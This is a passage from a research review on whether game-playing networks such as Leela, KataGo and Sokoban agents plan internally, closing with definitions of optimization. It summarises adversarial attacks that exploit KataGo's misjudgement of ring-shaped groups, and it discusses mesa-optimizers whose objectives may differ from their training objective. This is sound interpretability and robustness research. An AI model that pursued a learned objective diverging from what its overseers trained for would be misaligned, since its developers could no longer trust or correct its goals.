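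Without search, Leela's network chose the winning first move in slightly more than half of the problems. p.b. then looked for signs of calculation. A player who calculates should find long mates harder than short ones, but the network solved longer mates more often. A player who calculates should also be nearly certain of winning after finding a mate, but the network's predicted winning chance was only about 40% in the mates it solved, whatever their length, and about 30% in those it missed. Where White was far behind in material, the prediction fell to about zero even in problems the network solved.

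p.b. concluded that deliberate calculation cannot account for a substantial part of the network's skill, while accepting that it might occasionally help.

The result for depth is weak evidence because the trend may reflect how people compose problems. The composer of a short mate has to put the surprise into the first move, p.b. suggests, whereas a longer mate leaves room for it later. In mates from ordinary games, BT4's accuracy falls with length.

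The predicted winning chances are more informative than whether a puzzle was solved, since "solved" means only that the right move ranked first. In the forgotten puzzles of Sandmann and colleagues, the value head's estimate was roughly the chance of winning if the policy head chose the move. Suppose the policy head gives the winning move 40% and every other move loses. The predicted winning chance is then about 40%, even if the network would rate the position after the winning move as a certain win. A prediction near 40% could therefore reflect uncertainty about the first move. In that case the network has not worked out a forced mate, but it may still recognise the win one move later.

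### What p.b. and Jenner dispute

Jenner replied that the problems are probably too hard for the network. It may often get the first move right by luck, because the move looks natural, without detecting why it works. He and his co-authors had tried to exclude such cases by discarding every puzzle that a much weaker network could solve.

He predicted that on the composed problems, the weak network would give the right first moves a noticeable probability, and Leela would be much less confident than on his own puzzles. He also expected Leela to go wrong fairly often later in the line, even after a correct first move, and his interventions to have smaller effects if he repeated them on these problems. He offered to test the predictions if they disagreed about any of them.

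p.b. had considered filtering with a weaker network too, but expected critics to object that this selects the very puzzles that such networks are bad at.

Later results give Jenner some support. On Sandmann and colleagues' similarly filtered puzzles, the gap in T82's predicted winning chance between solved and forgotten puzzles was about four times as wide as the gap between solved and missed mates here. But the value head's average prediction for the solved puzzles was only 63.0%, far from the near certainty of an engine that has found the forced win.

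The wider objection is that multi-move patterns can explain all the evidence for look-ahead, including the damage from interventions on h4. According to p.b., a network that relies on patterns needs to see many versions of a combination before it knows all the conditions. A network that looks ahead needs less data because it combines two simpler skills, predicting moves and evaluating positions, and applies them to any position. It can therefore be certain of a mate that no one has seen before, and it can find very deep forced lines. A pattern-based network can't find these lines because the number of possible combinations grows so fast with depth that almost every deep one is new.

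The knight sacrifice also illustrates Jenner's answer, that patterns can gradually become more general. A network might learn that the pawn on h7 doesn't really protect g6 when the king is behind it, because the pawn can't safely leave its file. The same pattern would also help with sacrifices of other pieces on g6.

Jenner, too, expects that most of Leela's parameters store knowledge and patterns, and he finds it plausible that look-ahead contributes only a small part of its playing strength. But he objects to the claim that the composed problems *rule out* a larger contribution.

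p.b. and Jenner still disagree about whether there is a turning point between relying on patterns and searching. p.b. argues that a network improving through patterns has to store more and more, while one that has learned an algorithm can discard much of what it stored. Small networks sometimes make this change on toy tasks, when they start to generalise long after memorising their training examples (known as grokking). p.b. doubts that this happens in Leela. Jenner sees no such point between a look-up table and a plain tree search, because the need for stored knowledge starts to shrink as soon as a program does more than look up answers.

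### Boards that never occurred in training

In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained their own network so that they could control which positions it saw, which neither earlier study of Leela could do. The network has 270 million parameters and learned from ChessBench's best-move labels. Before training, they removed the positions that can arise only after a pawn promotion, about 2.5 million of the 528 million. The network therefore never saw three white queens, or two bishops of one side on squares of the same colour. The program did not restrict it to legal moves.

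The tests included such boards and two stranger kinds. In Chess960, the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order. The most extreme boards contain a king on each side, two to four white rooks and up to 15 white knights.

| Positions | Legal moves | Stockfish's first choice | One of Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 96.9% |
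| Puzzles with promoted pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% | 92.9% |
| Extra pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Two bishops on the same colour | 97.6% | 30.6% | 50.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
| Rooks and up to 15 knights | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

The network clearly learned how the pieces move in a way that generalizes to new boards. In the puzzles with promoted pieces, its only illegal moves were four by pinned pieces, which must stay put to shield their own king. It avoided this mistake in the other 338 puzzles with a pinned piece. In one of the four, it moved Black's queen from d5 to g2 to give mate, although this exposed Black's king to the white queen on b3. Checking legality takes little foresight, so these results provide little evidence about whether the network looks ahead.

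The figures for agreement with Stockfish are harder to compare, because the number of good moves differs from set to set. Puzzles allow the fairest comparison, since each normally has only one good move. Agreement on puzzles was less than 3 percentage points lower with the unfamiliar pieces, a difference that could be due to chance with 1,000 puzzles in each set. Accuracy on whole solutions fell from 58.8% to 54.7%.

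On boards with extra pieces, the network agrees with Stockfish about half as often as on ordinary ones, but that may overstate how much worse it plays. A side with an extra queen can often win in many ways, and ChessBench's labels give every forced mate the same value, so training did little to teach the network to choose the fastest mate, as Stockfish does.

The 88.8% top-ten rate in Chess960 starting positions is less impressive than it looks. At most 20 moves are legal, and only about 12 remain after excluding single-square pawn moves, which the network and Stockfish seldom choose. A random choice among 12 moves would be in the top ten 83% of the time. The network also favored two moves that are common openings in ordinary chess. From 959 shuffled starting positions, it advanced its c-pawn or d-pawn two squares in 72% of cases, compared with 28% for Stockfish.

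The network may have been guessing on the boards full of knights. Each has roughly 70 legal moves, so a random move would be Stockfish's first choice about 1.4% of the time and among its top ten about 14% of the time. White is so far ahead that many of these moves probably win, so counting missed mates in one would better measure whether the network can look even one move ahead.

### Whole games under changed conditions

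Mészáros and colleagues also entered the network in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish. It scored 61% in ordinary chess, finishing third of six, but only 36% in Chess960, which shuffles the starting positions of the pieces, finishing fifth. Bad first moves cannot explain the drop, because full-strength Stockfish played the first ten moves for each side in the Chess960 games. The network probably evaluates middle-game positions partly by where the pieces usually stand. Shuffling the pieces affects the weakened engines less because they search for their moves.

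The network's Lichess ratings in the two games were almost equal, at 1550 and 1571. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human opponents also rely on memorised openings and so play worse in Chess960 too. The ratings are only loosely comparable, because 57% of the Chess960 games were against humans, compared with 14% of the ordinary games.

In a third variant, Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king and tries to checkmate Black, while Black has the usual pieces and wins by capturing all of White's. The network came last against weakened versions of Fairy-Stockfish, an engine for chess variants, with a score of 15%. It won 31 of 250 games as White and 45 of 250 as Black. It did slightly better as Black, with familiar pieces and a new goal, than as White, with an unfamiliar army and the old goal, although Black has a small advantage in Horde anyway. As Black, it could also make considerable progress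 by taking undefended material, as in ordinary chess, without adapting to the new goal.

The title of the 2025 version emphasised what the network had learned to combine. The conference version, *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers*, describes the network's rule-following as robust and its strategic reasoning as more limited, which fits the data better than the earlier title. The network is much weaker than T82 or BT4, so they may not fail in the same ways.

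### How a Go network reads ladders

The ladder in Go is a simpler case, in which a player must calculate many moves ahead to tell whether a group of stones will be captured. Two players place black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and a player captures a connected group by filling all the empty points next to it, called its liberties. In a ladder, the attacker reduces a group to one liberty, the defender extends the group, and the attacker reduces it to one liberty again. This repeats diagonally across the board until the group reaches the edge and is captured. Another of the defender's stones in the ladder's path, called a ladder breaker, lets the group escape.

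Reading a ladder to its end can take about 60 moves, according to xela's Go forum post *How LZ reads out ladders*. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) notes that novices learn the technique early, yet the Go program ELF OpenGo often mishandled it.

*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (Du, 2023) examined how Leela Zero handles ladders without search. Leela Zero is an open-source replication of AlphaGo Zero, and its policy head learned to predict the results of a tree search. Du made 50 pairs of boards that were identical except that one board in each pair had a ladder breaker. The network gave the move that continues the ladder an average probability of 39.7% without the breaker and 3.4% with it.

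The network has 40 layers with 256 channels each, and each channel holds one number for every point on the board. Du copied activations from the board with the breaker into the run on the board without it. Copying only channel 118 in the first five layers produced 79.9% of the difference in log probability. The next most important channel produced 15.7%.

Five layers can detect a stone on a diagonal but cannot play out 60 moves one after another. The network's judgement formed about as early as its design allows, since information travels at most two points per layer. In one of Du's examples, this meant the breaker could not affect the ladder move before the fourth layer.

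Channel 118 also responded almost identically after Du moved a stone so that there was no ladder on the board. It seems to register a stone in a certain direction, and later layers seem to use this information if they detect a ladder. The network has separate mechanisms for the four directions in which a ladder can run. It evaluates ladders much less accurately when their starting sections are unusually short or long. Du attributes the errors on long starting sections to their rarity in the training data, since players almost never play a ladder out.

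A network trained on search results predicts the outcome of a long forced sequence from a few features of the current board, and its accuracy drops on positions unlike those in its training data. This is close to what p.b. means by a multi-move pattern. Leela's chess networks can pass information between any two squares in one layer, so they may solve similar problems differently.

### Cyclic groups and the limits of added search

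*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports a more serious failure. An attacker trained solely to beat KataGo played against a fixed copy of it and learned only from the attacker's own moves. The attacker gets KataGo to form a large group that closes into a ring, then surrounds and captures the group. It otherwise plays so badly that amateurs beat it.

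Without search, KataGo's network plays about as well as a top-100 European player, but it lost all 1,048 test games. Search helped surprisingly little, even at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. Its estimated winning chance typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and often fell only one move before the capture.

KataGo's developer then added ring-shaped positions to its training games. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new attackers against the improved versions. They also ran nine rounds of their own in which they trained the attacker and defender in turn.

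| KataGo network | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No search | 100% |
| Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| Original | 1 million | 82% |
| Original | 10 million | 72% |
| Trained on rings, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Trained on rings, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

The original network faced different attackers from the later ones, so the table does not measure how much the extra training helped, but it does show that each defence left weaknesses. The retrained networks beat the attacks they had trained against but lost to variants with a different size of ring or a different group inside it. According to Tseng and colleagues, humans find these differences subtle and the variants no harder to deal with. The networks' learning resembles adding cases to a list of exceptions one at a time.

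KataGo's developer suggested a cause in a comment on Du's post. A group is safe if it has two "eyes", enclosed points that the opponent cannot fill. The networks may estimate the number of eyes by passing partial counts from stone to stone. This would work for groups without a loop, which make up nearly all the groups in self-play. In a group with a loop, the network could count the same partial eye more than once and mistake a doomed group for a safe one. The developer had seen the same misjudgement in four independently trained programs. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the research project's website, reports that a transformer was vulnerable to the original attack too, so the fault isn't specific to convolutional networks.

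The developer's explanation would also account for the modest effect of search, which relies on the same network. If the network evaluates the ring as safe, the search spends few visits on the capture and gets favorable values until a line reaches it, so the mistake can persist even after ten million visits. A chess network with internal search could fail on unfamiliar positions for the same reason, so such a failure doesn't prove that the network lacks internal search.

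Another of KataGo's weaknesses is more closely related to looking ahead. In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones and then cannot recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. The attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits, although the network receives an input that marks such forbidden moves. A comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about this research, describes the error as a blind spot only two or three moves deep in both the policy and value heads. Search corrects this error more easily than the errors about rings. A network that reliably worked through the next three moves in any position would not have this blind spot.

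### The five hypotheses after these tests

A **memorised table** again fails to explain the results, since the network of Mészáros and colleagues solved most puzzles whose positions it could not have seen. **Heuristics about the present board** are consistent with that network's opening habits, its results in Horde, and Leela's low winning chances when it is behind in material. They may also explain many of the solved puzzles, because nobody removed the puzzles that a weaker network could solve.

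The evidence from Go supports multi-move patterns more than the other explanations. Training on search results can produce a quick test for the outcome of a long sequence, as it does with ladders, and the repeated repairs to KataGo fit the idea that these patterns have exceptions. Leela's chess networks may not work only in this way, because their design is different and interventions have traced future moves inside them.

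The networks may still use **look-ahead** in short, forcing lines. The tests count against look-ahead that works equally well everywhere, but Jenner and colleagues never claimed that. The puzzles with promoted pieces come closest to testing their claim, and accuracy there barely fell. A similar result on only those puzzles that a weak network fails would be good evidence that the skill carries over to new combinations. None of these tests supports **internal search**, but they are only weak evidence against it, given the example of KataGo.

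### Separating patterns from calculation

p.b. proposed retraining Leela on help-mates, problems in which Black cooperates with White to get checkmated. The pieces move as usual, but the defences that ordinary patterns have to allow for no longer matter. A network with a general look-ahead procedure would mainly have to change how it picks Black's moves, so it should learn quickly. Jenner agreed that Leela would learn faster than an untrained network, but he expected patterns to be responsible for most of that. Speed alone would therefore not settle the matter, and p.b. conceded that the result would be hard to interpret.

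The choice of positions could make the results of a help-mate test clearer. Co and Konuganti, in *Atomic Chess as a Counterfactual Benchmark for Quantifying Rule-Conditioned Generalization*, use a variant in which every capture also destroys the neighbouring pieces. They select positions where habits from ordinary chess conflict with the new rule. *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess* applies a similar filter in testing two language models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. On identical positions, their moves lost 2.1 to 4.6 times as much winning chance under atomic rules as under ordinary ones. Without the filter, the difference was hidden. A help-mate test should likewise use positions where a normal player would reject the cooperative reply, and it should include longer help-mates than those in the retraining.

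A deliberate gap in the training data would test the disagreement more directly. The knight sacrifice on g6 fails if a black bishop can block the rook's check on h6, which suggests the following experiment:

1. Find the ChessBench positions in which White's best move depends on such a block, by having Stockfish search them again with the block forbidden. Delete those where the best move changes.
2. Keep the later positions, in which the rook has already given check and Black has to find the block.
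3. Train one network on the remaining data and a second on a copy that lacks the same number of randomly chosen positions.
4. Test both on new positions where the sacrifice fails only because of the block, and on similar ones where it works.

The first network's training data would include the block as a move for Black, but never as a reason to reject a sacrifice. If the network looks ahead, it should reject the unsound sacrifices about as often as the second network does, and if it relies on patterns, it should play them. Withholding every blocked rook mate from training, and then every blocked mate, would measure how far the skill extends, which Jenner's spectrum leaves open.

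The experiment seems feasible with modest computing power. Mészáros and colleagues trained their network on four GPUs after deleting comparable data, and a quick filter for rooks, bishops and open files would leave fewer positions for Stockfish to search again. The two networks would also need to be equally strong in ordinary games, because otherwise a difference on the test positions might reflect general skill.

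## Look-ahead in networks trained in other ways

Leela, the ChessBench transformers and KataGo all learned from search results, so studying them alone cannot show whether a network needs such training to learn to look ahead. Search results reflect the consequences of later moves, so training on them may teach a network to look ahead. But any training that rewards good moves might do the same, because whether a move is good depends on what follows it. Other networks have learned from rewards, human games or solutions written out move by move, and researchers have looked for representations of future moves in several of them.

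### Sokoban networks that learned from rewards

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid with walls. The player cannot pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained networks to play Sokoban by model-free reinforcement learning, with no search to imitate and no program that predicted the result of a move. The networks learned only from rewards, which were a small penalty for every step, 1 point for each box pushed onto a target and 10 points for finishing the level.

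Training makes an action more probable if it turns out better than the network predicted, as in BT4's self-play without search. This provides feedback only on the action the network took, whereas Leela's search target provides feedback on every legal move in a position.

Their best network, DRC(3,3), has three layers that mainly pass information between neighbouring squares. It applies these layers three times before each action, using the same weights each time, and keeps its internal state from one action to the next. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of new levels. A large feed-forward network solved 96%, and a network designed to simulate future steps explicitly solved 84%.

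Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour alone, testing whether the network could handle new levels, learn from little data and play better with more time. As in chess, a large stock of heuristics might produce the same behaviour, so Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside a network of the same design. They trained one probe to predict whether a box will leave a given square and, if so, in which direction the next one will go. A second probe predicts the direction from which the player will next enter the square. Each probe's only input is the 32 numbers that one layer stores for that square, yet both did far better than probes applied directly to the network's input. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

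The network seems to store its plan by location rather than by time step. Even though they could read the whole board, probes for "the action in *n* steps" did only slightly better than probes on the input. Leela's future moves also show up on particular squares.

To test whether the network uses these plans, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short and a long route to the boxes. They added the probes' directions to the network's vectors to make the short route appear unused and the long route appear chosen. Depending on the layer, the player then took the long route and solved the level in 90% to 99% of cases, compared with about 30% for random directions. In 200 similar levels with two routes for a box, the success rate was 56% to 81%, compared with 4% to 32% for random directions. In Leela, however, Jenner and colleagues could not make the network play a move of their choosing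 by adding a probe's direction.

The same methods gave preliminary evidence of plans in a 24-block feed-forward network trained on the same rewards. The probe for boxes became more accurate up to about the 10th block and the probe for the player up to about the 16th, which may mean that the network computes the boxes' routes before the player's. This network is more similar to Leela, which also runs each layer only once.

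### How the recurrent network builds a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out how the weights of a DRC(3,3) network produce such plans. Each layer keeps 32 grids of numbers, called channels, with one number per square. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and identified 59 that hold parts of the plan. A high number in a "box right" channel means a box on that square will go right. If a box has to go down two squares and then right two, a "box down" channel has high numbers on the first two squares of the route, and a "box right" channel has them on the next two.

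The network builds such a route as follows:

1. **Start.** Filters on the input activate a few squares next to the boxes, the player and the targets.
2. **Extend.** Small sets of weights, called kernels, copy the activity to the next square along the route. Some work forwards from the boxes and others backwards from the targets. Weaker kernels pass activity to a channel for another direction, so routes turn mainly when they cannot continue straight.
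3. **Stop.** Walls and targets add negative values that cancel any further extension.
4. **Prune.** When a route runs into an obstacle, the negative values travel back along it through the same kernels. They erase its last few steps, which lets another route take over.
5. **Choose.** Where two directions compete on one square, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one soon remains alone.
6. **Act.** Further channels pick out the next action and pass it to the output.

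Separate long-term channels keep moves for later, for instance when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions.

Several interventions support this account. Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of solved levels by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. In a level with two equally good routes for a box, both routes were active at first, but within about two steps only one was. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the weights through which the two directions suppress each other, both routes stayed active. They found the same kinds of kernels in four more training runs.

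The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 level after Taufeeque and colleagues made its extension kernels 1.4 times as strong. This is only one level, but stored multi-move patterns for small boards would probably not have been enough to solve it, whereas a rule for extending a route by one square works on a board of any size. Nobody has found a comparable repeated step in Leela.

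This is also closer to internal search than anything researchers have found in Leela, because the network generates several routes, drops blocked ones and chooses between the rest. Its evaluation is crude, though, because the activity on a route does not reflect the route's length. The network tends to prefer shorter routes because they connect a box to a target sooner, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it take the longer of two routes. In the earlier paper *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) had looked for a predicted value attached to each plan and found none. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search in the sense of comparing plans by value. The mechanism found later fits that conclusion fairly well, although the strength of a route's activity partly functions as a value.

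### Why extra time helps one network and not the other

In the 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues, giving DRC(3,3) six extra processing steps before its first action raised its success rate by 4.7%, with larger gains on levels that need longer solutions. These steps help because an extension kernel reaches only a short way across the board, so planning a long route takes many rounds. Without the extra steps, the network sometimes acts before its plan is complete. In levels where the first box can block the rest, it pushed that box onto a target about four steps too early.

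Bush and colleagues found that the plans improved during such a pause. Five idle steps give the network 15 more passes through its three layers, or 45 more layers of computation, and the probes' predictions became more accurate over those passes. The network began to benefit from extra time at about the same point in training as the probes began to detect plans.

The network also learned to gain time for planning. It often walks in circles before an irreversible push, and its plan changes 60% faster while it circles than at other times.

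Leela can use extra time to find better moves only through the tree search outside the network. The network keeps no internal state between passes, so running it again on the same position repeats the same calculation and gives the same answer. Feeding the last layer's vectors back into the first layer would not help either, because the first layer was trained on vectors that describe a board.

Extra time does not always help a network, and a benefit from it does not prove that the network plans. DRC(3,3) gets slightly worse after more than 16 extra steps. In *Learning When to Think*, Salla and Stepputtis (2026) trained networks that apply one block up to eight times and learn from rewards when to stop. These networks used 3.3 repetitions on average across twelve tasks, mostly in control and robotics. Networks that always stopped after one repetition scored higher on two of those tasks.

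### A network that imitates people

Maia-3 learned to predict human moves, not the output of an engine. It is a transformer like Leela, with one vector per square, but has only eight layers and, in the version that Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied, 23 million parameters. One of its inputs is the rating of the player to imitate. For a rating *k*, this input is

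e = γ · e_weak + (1 − γ) · e_strong, with γ = (5000 − k) / 5000,

where e_weak and e_strong are two learned vectors. At a rating of 700 the mixture is 86% weak, and at 2500 it is half and half. The weights stay the same, so one can change the network's playing strength without retraining it.

Litman removed each of the 128 attention heads in turn, at 19 ratings from 700 to 2500, and measured how much the raw score of a given move changed. If *m*_ℓ is the total change from the heads in layer ℓ, the average depth of the computation is

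Σ_ℓ ℓ · m_ℓ / Σ_ℓ m_ℓ.

For knight moves that attack the king and queen at once, this average rose by 0.88 layers between the lowest and highest ratings. For similar forks by pawns, bishops and rooks, it rose by 0.52 to 0.55 layers, and it increased at each of the 18 steps in rating. Litman points out that human players also plan further ahead as they improve.

However, greater reliance on later layers need not mean that a network looks further ahead. Quiet moves and blunders also came to depend on later layers, with blunders shifting by 0.21 to 0.32 layers. On puzzles, Litman compared the solution's shift with that of the best other move in the same position. The difference was 0.15 layers for mates in one, 0.10 for mates in two, 0.12 for mates in three and about zero for sacrifices. Look-ahead should have produced the largest shifts for long mates and sacrifices. One of the heads that grows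 most with rating seems to link valuable pieces to squares from which a knight would attack them, which requires looking at most one move ahead.

A more direct test would be to overwrite the vector on the 3rd move's target square in Maia-3 at each rating and see whether the effect grows with rating. Even a positive result would not come from training without any search, because people calculate before they move. The human moves in the training data reflect that calculation, just as visit counts reflect a tree search.

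### Later moves inside an image model

Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*, trained an image generator to solve chess puzzles. A diffusion model turns random noise into a picture by removing the noise in steps. Theirs takes a picture of the board and redraws it with the piece to move marked in blue and its destination in red. They fine-tuned a general image-editing model on up to three million Lichess puzzles. The target was only the first move of each solution, without the reply or the follow-up. An engine had verified the solutions, so these labels also come from a search.

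The model found the correct first move in 56.0% of 10,000 new puzzles. Copying the move from the most similar training position gave the correct move in 18.6%. After a small change to one piece, the model kept its original move in 82.3% of positions where that move was still best and in 35.3% of those where it no longer was. The model therefore responds to how the change affects the position.

Razlighi and colleagues trained probes to detect future moves in a version that had learned from one million puzzles. A probe ranks squares by how likely they are to be part of the opponent's reply or the player's follow-up. The ranking excludes squares used by earlier moves, because the probe could otherwise just find the coloured marks.

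| Average precision of the ranking | Opponent's reply | Player's follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| Image model before chess training | 39.2% | 39.0% |
| Description of the board and the right first move | 40.9% | 41.4% |
| Image model after chess training | 47.8% | 47.1% |

The third row is a stricter baseline than the randomly weighted network that Jenner and colleagues used for Leela, because it gives the probe the right first move along with the board. The trained model still beats it by 7.0 and 5.7 percentage points. This is good evidence that training on first moves alone adds some information about later ones. Razlighi and colleagues report no intervention on that information, so the model may not use it to choose its move.

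Reading this network's move after one step of noise removal, instead of after repeated steps, raised accuracy from 56.0% to 62.5%, so the extra steps do not help it find better moves. The first step shows several candidate moves at once, with the most probable marked most strongly, and later steps settle on one of them partly by chance.

### Training on the later moves themselves

Some networks learn from the steps of a solution as well as its first move. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, by Schultz and colleagues, describes language models that learned to write out a search tree before choosing a move, so their playing strength is little evidence of look-ahead within a single pass. Being able to write down intermediate positions may even make a network less likely to learn to look ahead within a pass, just as the small path-finding transformers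 need fewer layers when they write out their steps.

Razlighi and colleagues measured how much training a model to produce later moves helps it find the first one. They trained one video model to draw up to eight moves of the solution, including the opponent's replies, and an otherwise identical model to draw only the first move. After the same amount of training on 400,000 puzzles, the multi-move model found the right first move in 24.6% of new puzzles and the single-move model in 21.4%. With a million puzzles, the figures were 41.7% and 33.7%.

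Better look-ahead may not explain the gain in chess, which was largest, at 14.7 points, in puzzles where the player makes only one move and fell to 6.3 points where the player makes four or more. The drawn continuation also isn't a reliable check on the first move. The model drew the opponent's best reply in 51.4% of puzzles after a right first move but in only 28.6% after a wrong one, when it tended to draw replies that let its mistake succeed.

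A simpler task isolates the effect of distance. Each map has two mirror-image corridors of equal length, and a wall partway down one determines which corridor to enter. A model that trained only on the first step chose correctly in 92.8% of maps when the wall was two squares away, 57.8% at three squares, and about half at five or more. A model that drew the next eight steps chose correctly in at least 99% of maps up to eight squares and in 91.6% at twelve. An equally long continuation that left the route did not help at five or more squares, so extra frames alone don't explain the result.

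But with eight times as much training, the model that saw only first steps solved every test map too. The network could therefore learn a distant consequence without seeing the intermediate steps, though much more slowly. Leela's very long training may likewise have made up for the missing steps of the search.

### What the cases have in common

| Network | Training signal | Architecture | Evidence of look-ahead |
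|---|---|---|---|
| Leela T82 | Visit shares from a tree search, and game results | Transformer, 15 layers, one pass | Probes and interventions on future moves, in selected puzzles |
| Sokoban DRC(3,3) | Rewards | Three layers with memory, run three times per action | Plans found, altered and traced to the weights |
| Sokoban feed-forward network | Rewards | 24 blocks, one pass | Plans found and altered, preliminary |
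| Maia-3 | Human moves | Transformer, 8 layers, one pass | Later layers matter more at higher ratings, no direct test |
| Image model | First moves of engine-checked puzzles | Pretrained diffusion model | Probes only |
| Video model | Whole solutions of such puzzles | Pretrained diffusion model | Draws later moves, and chooses better first moves |
| Language models of Schultz and colleagues | Search trees written as text | Language model, many passes | Search in the text, not shown within a pass |

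The Sokoban networks show that networks can learn to look ahead without being trained on search outputs, but not that every kind of training for good moves produces look-ahead. Sokoban has several features that may favour look-ahead, few of which are shared by chess. There is no opponent, so a route stays valid unless the player spoils it. Each push affects only neighbouring squares, which suits layers that work on neighbouring squares. A player who takes every box to the nearest target often gets stuck.

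The table also cannot be used to rank the training signals. Leela and DRC(3,3) differ in game, architecture, size and method of measurement as well as in training signal. The two video models come closest to a controlled comparison, but Razlighi and colleagues compared their accuracy, not their internal representations. BT4's self-play training used rewards in chess, but it started from a network that had already learned from search.

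### An experiment on the training signal

ChessBench contains most of what a controlled comparison would need. Its positions come from human games, so one can pair each with both the move a person played and the move Stockfish preferred. Copies of one transformer could train on the same positions with the same loss and differ only in the label. One copy would learn the human move, another Stockfish's move, and a third the move that leaves the best balance of material, which involves no look-ahead beyond the move itself. Stockfish limited to a depth of one would be unsuitable for the third label because, as Razlighi and colleagues note, it still follows captures until the position is quiet and evaluates the result with a network that learned from deeper searches.

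A fourth copy would learn from rewards. It should train on the recorded games, with more weight on moves by players who went on to win. If it played its own games, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, the positions would change too.

All four networks would then be tested on the same new puzzles, using patching of the 3rd move's target square, probes with the stricter baseline, and combinations missing from the training data. The labels differ in quality, so the networks would differ in strength, and a stronger network may look ahead more whatever labels it was trained on. The comparison should therefore use versions saved at the same puzzle accuracy, over several training runs. The material copy would probably never reach that accuracy, but it would show how large the measured effects are in a network trained on labels that don't require look-ahead. If search labels themselves increase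 look-ahead, the Stockfish copy should show larger effects than the human and reward copies at equal accuracy.

The same networks could help answer whether imitation can train a network to rely consistently on look-ahead when its heuristics favor a different move, a question Sandmann and colleagues raise about the forgotten puzzles. One would count how often each copy finds the right move in a middle layer and then drops it. Training a second version of each copy, with one block repeated 15 times instead of 15 different layers, would separate the effect of the training signal from that of recurrence.

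## Whether amortized search counts as optimization

Leela's policy network learned from an optimizer, a tree search that compares moves by their predicted results. The network may have become an optimizer itself, or it may only reproduce an optimizer's choices. Which is true depends partly on what the network computes and partly on what "optimization" means, which researchers define in at least four ways.

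### Search, selection and control

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines an optimizer by its internal structure. An optimizer must search through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective that it represents explicitly. A bottle cap is not an optimizer under this definition, even though it keeps water in the bottle, because the search was done by its designer.

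Training is an optimizer under this definition, because it searches for weights that give a low loss. If the trained network also carries out a search, Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimizer, and its objective may differ from the one used in training. They compare training to evolution, which selects for reproduction. Evolution produced plants, which follow the heuristics it selected, but it also produced humans, who pursue their own goals and some of whom decide not to have children.

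Leela's policy head was trained to match the search's output, not to win. A network that searched for winning moves would therefore have a different objective from the one it was trained on, and the loss would penalise it wherever the search had ranked a worse move higher.

In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Hubinger explained why he and his co-authors chose this definition over a behavioural one, which attributes goals to anything that acts as if it had them. They wanted to estimate how likely training is to produce an optimizer, and that is difficult without knowing what an optimizer looks like inside.

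*Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) replied that this definition covers only one of two kinds of optimization. **Selection** tries out options, gets feedback on each, and then outputs one. **Control** gets only one attempt. A heat-seeking missile cannot fly several routes and keep the best, and each turn it makes changes which turns are possible later. A process counts as selection only if it has certain internal parts, such as a set of options and a way to evaluate them, whereas only results matter for control.

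A chess engine is a controller because it plays each game once, but it uses selection to choose its moves. Demski thinks systems start to resemble agents before they use selection in this way. A plant, for example, achieves complicated ends in complicated surroundings, although no part of it seems to represent a target.

Demski could not find a precise boundary between selection and control. One proposal was that only the final result matters in selection, while every step matters in control, but evolution is clearly selection and has no final result. Demski suggests that the terms may describe two ways of analysing a system, and that both are useful for game-playing programs.

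### Steering towards a target

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, defines optimization in terms of the whole physical system, including whatever is being changed. An optimizing system tends to move from a wide range of starting configurations into a much smaller set of target configurations, even if something disturbs it on the way.

One of Flint's examples of an optimizing system is a program that computes the square root of two by repeatedly improving an estimate. If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, the next steps correct the error and the program still reaches 1.41421. A tree that loses a branch keeps growing. Billiard balls are not an optimizing system, because they come to rest somewhere else if someone nudges one of them.

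Flint describes systems by how much disturbance they withstand, how clearly they divide into an engine and an object, and whether a tiny change would give them a different target. He does not try to identify which part of a system does the optimizing, a question he compares to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting.

The wiki page *Defining optimization* describes a standard objection to definitions based on outcomes. Whatever a system does, one can claim that its target was the exact outcome it produced. Flint's definition avoids most such cases because it requires the system to reach the same small set of outcomes from many starting points.

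### Direct and amortized optimization

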